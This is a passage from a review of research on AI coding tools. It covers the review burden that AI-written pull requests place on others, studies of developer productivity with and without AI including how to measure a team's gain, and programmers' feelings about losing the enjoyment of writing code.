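*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, a share no lower than in early 2024, before agents. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The rate dropped below 30% for people operating fleets of agents.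 This suggests most programmers who use AI still get their work reviewed, and a few very productive ones account for most of the gap.

### Costs passed on to others

When an author submits AI-written code without checking it properly, someone who gained nothing from the tool has to check it instead. Programmers who complain about this often call the result "AI slop", meaning low-quality work mass-produced with AI. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts about it from the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News.

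One poster said their team had shortened its development time but then spent more time on review. Another felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". A third complained that pull request authors were using reviewers to evaluate the AI's output and supply the next prompt. That complaint is consistent with the many instructions to AI tools that Duma and colleagues counted. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five each. In the queue model, a reviewer who receives five a day and can clear five a day never catches up.

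The posts are good evidence of what people complain about but poor evidence of how common the complaint is, because Baltes and colleagues found them in September 2025 by searching for the phrase "AI slop", which people seldom use when they are happy with AI. The same researchers argue in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) that the problem is a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using a shared resource, here reviewers' attention, and together they exhaust it.

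The comparison works best for open-source software, where reviewers are often volunteers and anyone can submit a change. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from maintainers and from people who mentor newcomers. One maintainer wrote that rejecting AI-made pull requests takes longer than writing the code would have. A mentor had enjoyed correcting beginners' mistakes, because they came from a real effort to learn, but now felt "like we are doing free work for robots". Another mentor could no longer tell from a newcomer's code what had confused them. In January 2026 the curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws, after the share that described a real flaw had fallen from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty.

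Afroz and colleagues also compared 294 projects in 2025 with a forecast based on the projects' earlier history. Pull requests increased, and the merge rate for people who contributed only once was 18% below the forecast. Under this method, any departure from the forecast counts as an effect of AI, though other things may have changed in 2025.

AI slop pull requests have been concentrated in a small number of projects. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose title or label marked them as slop. They found 1,786 in only 76 projects, and two of those projects accounted for 42% of the total. Half of the affected projects had fewer than five. The total is a minimum, because maintainers can close a bad pull request without labelling it. The monthly count rose from 62 in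 January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May, with similar numbers in June and July. Maintainers of the worst-hit projects have a serious grievance, but most popular projects had not marked any pull requests as slop.

The time spent checking code is easier to manage inside a company, because the author and the reviewer have the same employer. A manager can count both people's hours and give reviewers more time, or make authors do more of the checking. Some of the teams Baltes and colleagues describe refuse to review changes of more than 500 lines, and others have authors walk reviewers through the code in person. In the example, suppose the author spends ten more minutes testing and explaining her change, and this cuts the review from 35 minutes to 15. The team then spends 65 minutes instead of 75, which is less than the 70 it would have taken by hand. The author now saves ten minutes compared with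 coding by hand, instead of 20, so she may need persuading.

### Reading other people's code was always part of the job

Before AI coding tools existed, programmers already reviewed each other's work and maintained code written by people who had long since left. On one view, then, objecting to reading unfamiliar code means objecting to programming itself. Some reviewers also see no fundamental change. In the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 19.2% apply the same criteria before reviewing a pull request whether a person or an AI wrote it. One respondent pointed out that a human submits every pull request at work and is equally responsible for it either way.

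Reviewing code was already part of the job, which is a good answer to programmers who refuse to review AI-written code at all. It is a weaker answer to those who object to the amount of review. A programmer who used to review for one hour a day and now does it for four has a different job, even if her contract already mentioned both writing and reviewing code.

Reviewers have also lost some of the signs they relied on. The survey asked about a change that reorganises code without altering what it does and has passed all the automatic tests. 52.3% would probably accept it from a person without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept it from an AI. The true gap is probably smaller, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation. Some gap makes sense, though, because a colleague who says that nothing else changed has usually been through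 the code and is staking her reputation on it.

Many respondents cared more about whether a person had understood the code than whether an AI had written it. Before reviewing AI-written code, 66.5% wanted the tests to pass and 56.9% wanted a clear description. Several said that AI-assisted work from experienced colleagues was easy to review. So a manager who hears complaints about review should first find out whether programmers check their code before submitting it. If they do, the manager can much more persuasively reply that review was always part of the job.

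Glyph (2026) argues in *What Is Code Review For?* that code review is not for catching bugs. Reviewers also use it to share knowledge of the code and to teach, and a team that uses it mainly for those purposes would want a way to find errors that doesn't depend on a tired colleague.

### Letting AI do the reviewing

If human review is too slow, a team can also use an AI reviewer, which starts at once and doesn't get bored. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, conversations started by an AI reviewer had 30.6% fewer rounds than human reviews of human-written code, though some may have been short because nobody replied. In the projects that Duma and colleagues studied, AI tools were already the only reviewers of more than half of the reviewed pull requests, including human-written ones.

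In the queue model, if an AI tool catches the routine mistakes first, and a reviewer who receives 4.75 changes a day can then clear six instead of five, the average wait drops from four days to less than one. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a similar sequence. An AI tool comments on a draft, and the programmer revises it and confirms that the description is accurate. A colleague sees it only after that, with a summary from other AI tools. The programmer's confirmation matters because it puts part of the checking back on the person who saved time by using AI.

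The main doubt about AI reviewers is which problems they miss. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI review tools on 446 pull requests that changed instruction files, which tell an agent how to work in a particular project. The researchers counted how many of the human reviewers' valid concerns each tool also raised, and reached the conclusion in the title. This is a hard test, since what belongs in such a file depends on things the team knows and may never have written down. It also gives the tools no credit for problems the human reviewers overlooked. But unwritten knowledge matters in ordinary code too. An AI reviewer that doesn't know about the shop's phone app has no more reason than the agent did to check whether the app needs the discount-code fix.

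AI review works better for flaws that are visible in the code itself. Agents spotted the security flaws they had introduced in about 70% of reviews, for example. A team can find out what its tool misses by running it on old pull requests with known faults, and then have people concentrate on the kinds it missed. Bainbridge's point about rare events still applies, though. The more errors the AI reviewer removes, the fewer are left for the human reviewer to find, and the harder it is to keep looking.

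## Measuring whether a team gains once review is counted

In the invented example above, an AI coding tool saved its user 20 minutes but added 25 minutes of review for her team. To find out what happens in real teams, some researchers time people on similar tasks with and without AI, and others look in company records for what changed when people started using it. The experiments are better at ruling out other causes, while the records cover far more people and newer tools. Researchers have rarely timed the reviewers, so most of the evidence on review comes from counting pull requests and comments.

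### A slowdown in early 2025

The best-known experiment, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do anyway, about two hours long on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for.

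The researchers defined the tasks before randomizing because people with AI may write longer code or split the same work into more pull requests. The number of lines or pull requests can therefore rise without anyone getting more done.

Developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected to take 24% less time, and afterwards still believed they had taken 20% less. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

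In the screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects well enough to work fast by hand, which raises the success rate the AI needs to break even. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.

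The trial measured only part of the work of review. Developers spent about as long on changes after review whether or not they had used AI, so reviewers apparently didn't find much more to fix. But nobody timed the reviewers. They probably had more to read, because developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take.

The 19% figure comes from a test of models from the first half of 2025, whose time horizon was about an hour. Becker and colleagues expected that better models could speed up even developers like these, so in late 2026 the figure is old evidence for the claim that AI slows programmers down. But the gap between how fast the developers felt and how fast they were is still a good reason to distrust impressions. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in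 March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR doubts that the effect is so large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the earlier gap.

### Why METR could not repeat the experiment

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. In February, METR (2026) reported that the original developers had taken 18% less time with AI (with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so either group may have gained nothing. METR considers the results very weak evidence of how much AI helps, mainly because many developers had become unwilling to work without it.

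Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each with or without AI, and four take five hours by hand but only one with AI. Using AI would cut her total from 32 hours to 16. If she enters all ten tasks in the experiment, a coin flip will decide whether she can use AI on each one. She will probably have to do about two of the four long tasks by hand, losing four hours on each. So she keeps those four out and does them with AI on her own. The researchers see only the six tasks on which AI makes no difference, and conclude that it saves no time.

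Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. A developer whose work consists mostly of such tasks may not sign up at all. Tasks can also drop out after they are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the tasks that dragged on longest, the remaining ones make working by hand look faster than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with the rules.

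All of this hides time savings, so METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. The effect of other flaws is harder to interpret. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks because AI was good at them, so the hours saved may overstate the benefit. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

Developers who refuse to work without AI must get something from it, but that may not be speed. One said that going without it would be like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. In the 2025 trial, some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor even though the group had been slower with AI.

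METR (2026) also tried to estimate the time saved without asking anyone to give up AI. An LLM read 5,305 records of coding-agent sessions by seven METR staff in January and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do each job by hand. By this estimate, the seven worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those jobs.

Epoch AI, a research group that used a similar method on the team behind OpenAI's Codex, points out that such figures overstate the gain, because some of the code would not have been worth writing without AI. Suppose an agent spends ten minutes on a script that would have taken five hours to write by hand and that saves the team half an hour of other work. The team gains 20 minutes, but the method would count nearly five hours saved.

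### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most detailed evidence on a whole team's work, including review, comes from one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told its several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

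In April 2026, ten months after the announcement, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The 246 developers who were active in both periods increased their pull requests by about the same factor, so the company did not reach its target by hiring more productive people.

To find out how much of the rise came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using Cursor or Claude Code, and adjusted for the rise over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. They didn't just compare users with non-users because the early adopters had already opened far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used the tools. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, or 1.5 times as many, while those colleagues go from 10 to 12,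 or 1.2 times as many. The effect of AI is then 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, a gain of 25%. Dividing by the colleagues' rise accounts for everything that affected the whole company, such as a busy season or the pressure of the new target.

The method works only if, without AI, the adopters would have changed at the same rate as their colleagues. They did so in the months before they started using it. This supports the assumption but can't prove it, because someone may start using AI and start working harder in the same month.

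On this method, a developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. At the level of use in April 2026, the total gain was 1.46-fold, which He and colleagues take as their main estimate. It is well below 2.09 because much of the rise came in early 2026 among AI users and non-users alike. AI may have caused part of that shared rise, for instance through AI reviewers that handled everyone's code. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect on the company's output between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold.

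The lower end of that range is uncertain. Developers who complete more work also build up more AI-written code, so heavy use may partly be a result of high output. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but that comparison has the same problem. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, estimated average gains from adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. These methods may understate a gain that grows with use, and few non-users were left for comparison by early 2026.

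A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the count. The researchers looked for signs that developers had split their work into smaller pull requests, but the median one had grown from 35 lines to 61. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. They had not padded the count with routine chores either. At the April 2026 level of use, a developer opened 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many overall. The growth in bug fixes could mean that developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones made with AI, and the researchers had no bug reports to show which. They also could not tell how much the added code accomplished, since AI tends to write longer code.

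Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not fully explain the difference. The pattern fits METR's 2025 trial, in which developers worked on projects that were ten years old on average.

### What happened to review at that company

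The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle in the same time. The company coped mainly by having AI tools do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
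| Approved by a person without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comments doubled. To keep commenting on 39% of pull requests, each reviewer would have had to comment on about twice as many.

The pull requests that people did comment on also took longer. Before the surge, nine in ten were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of review.

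Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work did not rise. After merging an AI-written change, authors were more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but caution that these measures miss service failures and code that is becoming harder to change.

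The company probably came out ahead in working time, even with review counted. Reviewing already takes up part of its employees' working days, and pull requests per active day still rose from 1.4 to 2.5. But some of that gain came from people reading less of the code. Design work and mentoring may also have suffered, and the records don't cover either. The tools were a smaller expense. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request at the April rate.

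He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it had unlimited AI budgets, many new projects and managers who pushed hard for adoption. They advise treating its gains as an upper bound for the industry rather than an average.

### Pull requests at Microsoft and releases on GitHub

A larger study, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025 and compared each engineer's output from week to week. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light Copilot use than in weeks when they didn't use it, 39% more in weeks of moderate use, and 40.5% more in weeks of heaviest use.

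Someone who spends more of the week coding will use Copilot more and finish more work anyway, so the researchers compared weeks with similar hours in code editors and web browsers. They also checked whether heavy users were simply using more AI of every kind that week, but using Microsoft's AI in programs such as Word and Excel did not predict more pull requests. Teammates' output rose by only 1–2% in an engineer's heavy weeks, so a team-wide deadline is an unlikely explanation. The effect was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files.

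The engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' work in those weeks, so they weren't writing more by cutting back on reviews. But clearer tasks or fewer meetings could also explain both increases. Heilman and colleagues accept that easier work or a burst of motivation could explain part of the result. They work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Their study doesn't measure how long colleagues spent reviewing the extra pull requests.

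Code in a merged pull request still has to be released before customers can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, from lines of code to releases, which are versions packaged for users. They matched each developer who started using an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the year before, because someone from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. One pull request often contains several commits.

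| | Line completion | Agents that work under the developer's supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Together the two kinds of tool raise commits by about 140% and releases by about 30%. Adding autonomous agents brings the rise in commits to 180%, which the paper's summary compares with the 30% rise in releases. That comparison overstates the gap, because Demirer and colleagues could not measure how autonomous agents affect releases. Even without those agents, releases rise much less than commits.

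Their explanation is that each stage also needs human work, such as checking, coordinating and deciding, which AI has sped up less. In their model, suppose one stage delivers A times as much as before while the people at the next stage put in the same effort. The output of that next stage is then multiplied by:

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 and the −3 come from fitting the model to the results for line completion. If twice as much code arrives, the next stage produces 43% more. The increase can never exceed 59%, however much code arrives, because the first term shrinks towards zero and leaves only the 0.25. Applying the formula over the five steps from lines of code to releases gives a ceiling of about 9% on the increase in releases, close to the measured 10%. So a tool that only writes code faster can do little to increase releases, even if it writes code instantly. Agents do better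 because they also help at later stages.

Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because a project that releases a new version every month could put twice as much into each one without changing the count. The data cover only public projects, and the release figures cover only developers who had already made releases.

They also found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps did not increase. The share that got fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the new apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. App store data provide little information about the software that companies build for their own use, which is what many programmers work on.

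### Why the results differ

The results range from a 19% slowdown to a doubling, partly because the researchers measured different things. METR timed fixed tasks, He and colleagues and Heilman and colleagues counted pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues counted releases as well. The amount of code can rise far more than the work people get done. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the total output of each Anthropic researcher, assuming that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025, though others at METR disagree.

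The tools also changed. In Demirer and colleagues' data, agents that work under supervision raised commits about three times as much as line completion did. Studies of earlier periods tend to find smaller gains. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI raised the code contributions of 160,097 developers by 3.6%, when it wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States.

It is less clear whether gains grow because people get better at using AI or because the models improve. A study by He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after new models came out. But only 36 developers still had months without AI after the last of those releases, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to better models, because the gains of early Claude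 Code users rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. If practice matters most, a team with poor results after a month should wait before judging the tools, whereas a team that starts late will lose little if the models matter most.

Most companies are not as well placed as the one He and colleagues studied. DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, found that pull requests rose by only 10–15% between November 2024 and February 2026. Between two of its reports, people who didn't use AI went from merging 1.2 pull requests a week to 1.5. A manager who credits AI with a team's whole increase would include gains like these, though non-users may benefit indirectly from their colleagues' tools.

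The evidence on quality conflicts too. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. Developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains. He and colleagues didn't measure incidents, so the flat revert rate they found doesn't contradict this. The company they studied may also have been unusually good at handling the extra code.

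### How a team can measure its own gain

A team can measure its gain by counting the work that lasts and dividing it by everyone's hours, including reviewers' hours.

1. Take a baseline of at least three months from before the tools arrived. Count pieces of work that someone asked for and agreed on beforehand, such as a feature or a reported bug, instead of pull requests.
2. If the tools are new to the team, give them to half the developers first and to the rest two months later. The people still waiting show what would have changed anyway. Let a draw decide who goes first, because volunteers may already be the most productive.
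3. If everyone already uses AI, list the next few weeks' tasks and flip a coin for each, as METR did. Keep a record of every task that people hold back or abandon, and ask why. If many of them are tasks that AI would have sped up, the experiment will understate the gain.
4. In a few sample weeks, have everyone write down their hours on the day they work them. Include the time reviewers spend instructing agents and the time anyone spends repairing merged code.
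5. After three to six months, check which finished pieces of work are still in use. Leave out any that the team reverted or had to replace because they were faulty, but don't penalise planned experiments that it always meant to remove.

Suppose a six-person team finishes 120 pieces of work in the baseline quarter, of which 100 are still in use six months later. It spends 1,500 hours writing and 300 reviewing, so it produces 5.6 lasting pieces of work per 100 hours. In a quarter with AI, it finishes 200 pieces, of which 150 last, and spends 1,400 hours writing and 600 reviewing, which gives 7.5 per 100 hours. Finished work rose by 67%, but lasting work per hour of writing and review rose by about 35%. The team should compare that gain with how much its output varied between earlier quarters, because one large project can shift a small team's figures by as much.

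The team should also watch for signs that its count is misleading. If pull requests shrink as their number grows, people may be splitting up their work. If bug fixes grow faster than features, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied, the team should check how many of the bugs are in recent AI-written code. A rise in evening and weekend work means some of the gain comes from longer hours. If pull requests climb while releases and finished requests stay level, the work is probably waiting at a later stage, such as testing or a manager's decision.

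Silent approvals are harder to interpret, since a reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing to say. Each month the team can pick 20 silently approved changes at random and have someone who hasn't seen them review them thoroughly. If that person finds few problems, the lighter reviews are saving time. If she finds many, the hours she and the programmers who wrote the changes spend fixing them are a sample of the time missing from the team's figures.

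## Enjoyment of writing code as a reason to object

Even if a team gains from AI coding tools after counting review time, its programmers may enjoy the work less. Many took up programming because they like writing code, and counts of pull requests and hours worked don't measure that enjoyment. Losing it seems to keep few people from using the tools. Few of the scientists who explained why they don't use AI tools mentioned enjoying writing code, and several of the programmers who have written about the loss use coding agents themselves.

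### What programmers say they lose

Brennan (2026) argues in *Why I Don't Have Fun With Claude Code* that people automate tasks when they want only the outcome. Brennan uses a dishwasher because only the clean dishes matter, but knits by hand because knitting is enjoyable. Much of programming is like knitting for Brennan, who enjoys turning a problem into code and working out how a system fits together. With an agent, Brennan gets the software without doing either. Brennan is happy to hand over boilerplate, the repetitive code that many programs need.

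Isene (2026), in *Process vs. Result*, makes the same distinction. Isene still writes programs by hand for an old pocket calculator, where the coding is the fun, but uses Claude Code where the finished program matters more, and has produced far more with it. Isene writes that, to people who love the process, AI feels like someone else doing a crossword they wanted to solve.

Orchard (2026), in *Grief and the AI Split*, argues that there have always been programmers who love the craft and programmers who mainly want the program to run. In Orchard's account, both groups used the same editors and shipped the same products, so nobody could tell them apart until AI tools made them choose how to work. Orchard, who learned BASIC at seven to make things happen on a screen, feared that the puzzles would disappear, but found that they had moved to designing the whole program and directing the assistant.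 Orchard still grieves for the open web and a changing career. The programmer Nolan Lawson, whom Orchard quotes, mourns the coding itself, including the feeling of "holding code in our hands and molding it like clay".

Some programmers belong to both camps, though, depending on the project. Isene does, and so does the writer of an article for the technical publisher O'Reilly about Orchard's essay.

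In *The Joy of Programming*, Rinaldi (2026) writes that AI has increased the pleasure of turning ideas into software but nearly destroyed the thrill of cracking a hard problem. Rinaldi no longer drops an idea for lack of skill or time, and recently made a video game for a conference booth that would once have been too much work. But Rinaldi also remembers working out how an online grade book, built around 1996, could handle any teacher's way of weighting grades. An agent now solves such problems in seconds or minutes, and Rinaldi sees little reason to spend hours on them by hand. Switching the tool off therefore doesn't bring the pleasure back, which weakens the advice that people who miss coding by hand should simply carry on doing it. Rinaldi feels the loss more than the gain, and admits that this is a known human bias.

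Others miss the pride of having made something. The programmer behind the blog Beej's Bit Bucket compares using agents to managing a team. A manager says the team built the product, so by the same reasoning the agents built the program. "I don't feel like I did anything," the blogger writes.

In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) fears losing the skill of coding. Malouf is an engineer at a large technology company who has coded for over ten years. On a simple coding test, Malouf could have taught the solution to someone else but could not write it, and gave up. One failed test is weak evidence that AI caused this, since people get rusty at exercises they seldom do at work, and the trial of learning with AI covered only new skills. Still, losing a skill may lower a programmer's future pay whether or not she enjoyed using it, so it is a separate concern from losing enjoyment.

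Capella Sánchez (2026), in *Writing code by hand is over, forever*, found the same change liberating. After 18 years of daily coding, Capella Sánchez stopped almost overnight, once explaining a change to Claude Code became faster than making it by hand. Improvements that would have waited now start with a prompt. The team merges about 300 pull requests a month instead of 200, without more bug reports, and each developer chooses which AI tool to use. Someone who cares mostly about how much gets built has good reason to like this arrangement, but it offers less to someone who enjoyed writing the code.

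### Happiness scores and employer reviews

People who write essays like these have strong feelings, so the essays can't show how common either reaction is. Surveys of happiness at work seem to offer a check. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 22.2% of 18,876 respondents were happy at work, 32.6% were not, and 45.1% called themselves "complacent". Stack Overflow reports that happiness fell from the year before.

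These figures can't show that AI is the cause. The question covers the whole job, including pay, managers and the risk of layoffs. The mix of respondents also changed, with the share who were freelance or self-employed rising from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year. Low happiness was also reported before coding agents became common, in Uspenski's *80% of developers are unhappy*, which discusses Stack Overflow's 2024 survey. That 80% seems to combine the complacent with the unhappy, and the same sum for 2026 is 78%.

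*Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) reports on comments about AI on Glassdoor, a website where workers review their employers. In this year's reviews, 53% of these comments were negative and 43% positive, whereas 81% were positive in 2019. Software engineers were among the occupations that skewed positive, while insurance claims adjusters were the most hostile, at 98% negative. Among the office workers who write these reviews, programmers are therefore less opposed to AI than the others.

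But the reviews are weak evidence of whether programmers still enjoy coding. Of the positive comments, 44% were about the company benefiting from the AI boom and 41% were about the company using AI well. An engineer at a firm that sells AI products could praise it for benefiting from the boom while hating how the tools had changed her workday. Fear of replacement was the most common of the complaints that Merchant lists from the report, at 20%, and none of those complaints was about losing enjoyable work.

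Reviewers also seem to react to how their employer handles AI. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports that the AIDE Institute, a research group, found that 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative at companies whose leaders promised more than they carried out, compared with 7.2% at companies that did more than their leaders said.

### Comparing work with and without AI

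In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 people, 33 of them software engineers, to rate 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. The table shows the average ratings for six of the statements.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed | 4.25 | 3.02 |
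| I have control over the code design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I switch between different tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| I solve challenging problems without interacting with other people | 3.85 | 4.06 |
| I write large blocks of original code from scratch | 3.44 | 3.52 |

The drop in deep focus fits the essays, though not everyone reported it. With AI, 26 people rated their focus lower, 18 the same and four higher. The last two rows seem to contradict Rinaldi, because people reported solving hard problems and writing original code about as much as before. But a programmer whose agent solved a problem could still agree that she had solved it without other people. The near-identical ratings for writing code are also odd, since these people use tools that write it for them. Some may have counted the AI's code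 as their own.

Across all the statements, the average decline was 0.64 points for programmers with at least five years' experience and 0.10 for newer ones. This fits Isene's view that people who have spent decades on a craft have more to lose, and Rinaldi's hope that newcomers will enjoy creating with AI without missing anything. The newer programmers may also have little to compare programming with AI to, since 12 of the 14 had programmed without it for two years or less.

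Nine other respondents had never programmed with AI. They rated work without it the same as the users did, at 3.76 on average, but expected work with it to be much worse, at 2.50 compared with the users' 3.27. They may be overestimating the loss, or they may be avoiding AI because they would lose more than most people. Each of them could find out by trying it for a few weeks. All these ratings come from memory and from a small group of volunteers, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than their size.

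Other surveys report more enjoyment. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, a 2025 study of experienced developers who use agents, respondents rated their enjoyment of coding with agents, compared with coding without them, at 5.11 out of 6. This sample would exclude people who tried agents, disliked them and stopped. Respondents also enjoyed collaborating with agents more than delegating work completely, and they preferred to lead when discussing ideas with them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites similar findings for employees in general, who found work more satisfying when they took part in the decisions and stayed accountable for the result.

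In the field study *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), nearly half the developers disagreed that AI makes their work more fulfilling, and on average they were neutral about whether it improves their motivation. These answers don't show that AI makes their work less fulfilling.

Burnout can also be mistaken for a loss of enjoyment. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) surveyed people in many technology jobs, including designers and product managers. The share reporting significant burnout rose from 44.7% to 55.7% in a year, yet 42.6% still enjoyed their work very much or extremely, and only 20.6% enjoyed it slightly or not at all. Asked how AI had changed their view of themselves as professionals, 49% felt it had amplified them, while 19% felt less sure of their place or less valuable. One respondent missed "feeling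 smart and having aha moments". A manager whose team is unhappy should find out whether people dislike the new kind of work or have too much of it, because a lighter workload would help only with the second.

None of these surveys randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. A programmer can run that test on herself for several weeks by flipping a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, then rating her enjoyment when she finishes. It would also help to note which parts she liked or disliked, since a dull hour of checking may follow an interesting hour of design. This method would miss the effect that Rinaldi describes, in which working by hand loses its appeal because an agent could do the job. To detect that, she would have to compare her ratings with how she felt about similar work before she had the tools, and people tend to remember the past as better than it was.

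### Which tasks programmers want to keep

Developers can object to AI on some tasks and welcome it on others. In *AI Where It Matters*, Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) surveyed 860 developers at Microsoft in July 2025 about 20 kinds of task, and asked how far each one fitted their sense of who they are professionally. Coding had the highest share who agreed that it did, at 97%, followed by learning at 93.5% and system design at 91.3%. Only 41.9% identified with setting up and maintaining the environments that software runs in, and 31.4% with writing documentation.

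One developer did not want AI to write code because "That's the part I enjoy and is the core of my work". Another wanted it to write the boilerplate and test cases "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write".

Developers were slightly less open to AI support on the tasks they identified with, yet they used AI more on them. Choudhuri and colleagues think the developers were protecting their ownership of the work while using AI to get better at it. Developers may also have used AI more on these tasks because the AI tools of mid-2025 were most useful for writing code, the task developers identify with most.

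*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a later paper apparently based on the same survey, classified 448 respondents' written answers about how much independence they would grant an AI. For development work, the typical limit was that AI could write the code but needed the developer's approval before it took effect, so most did not insist on writing all their code themselves. Developers who identified more strongly with a task granted AI less independence on it, but this effect was small, and experience with AI and tolerance for risk mattered more. A task's importance, its difficulty and the developer's accountability for it made no clear difference overall.

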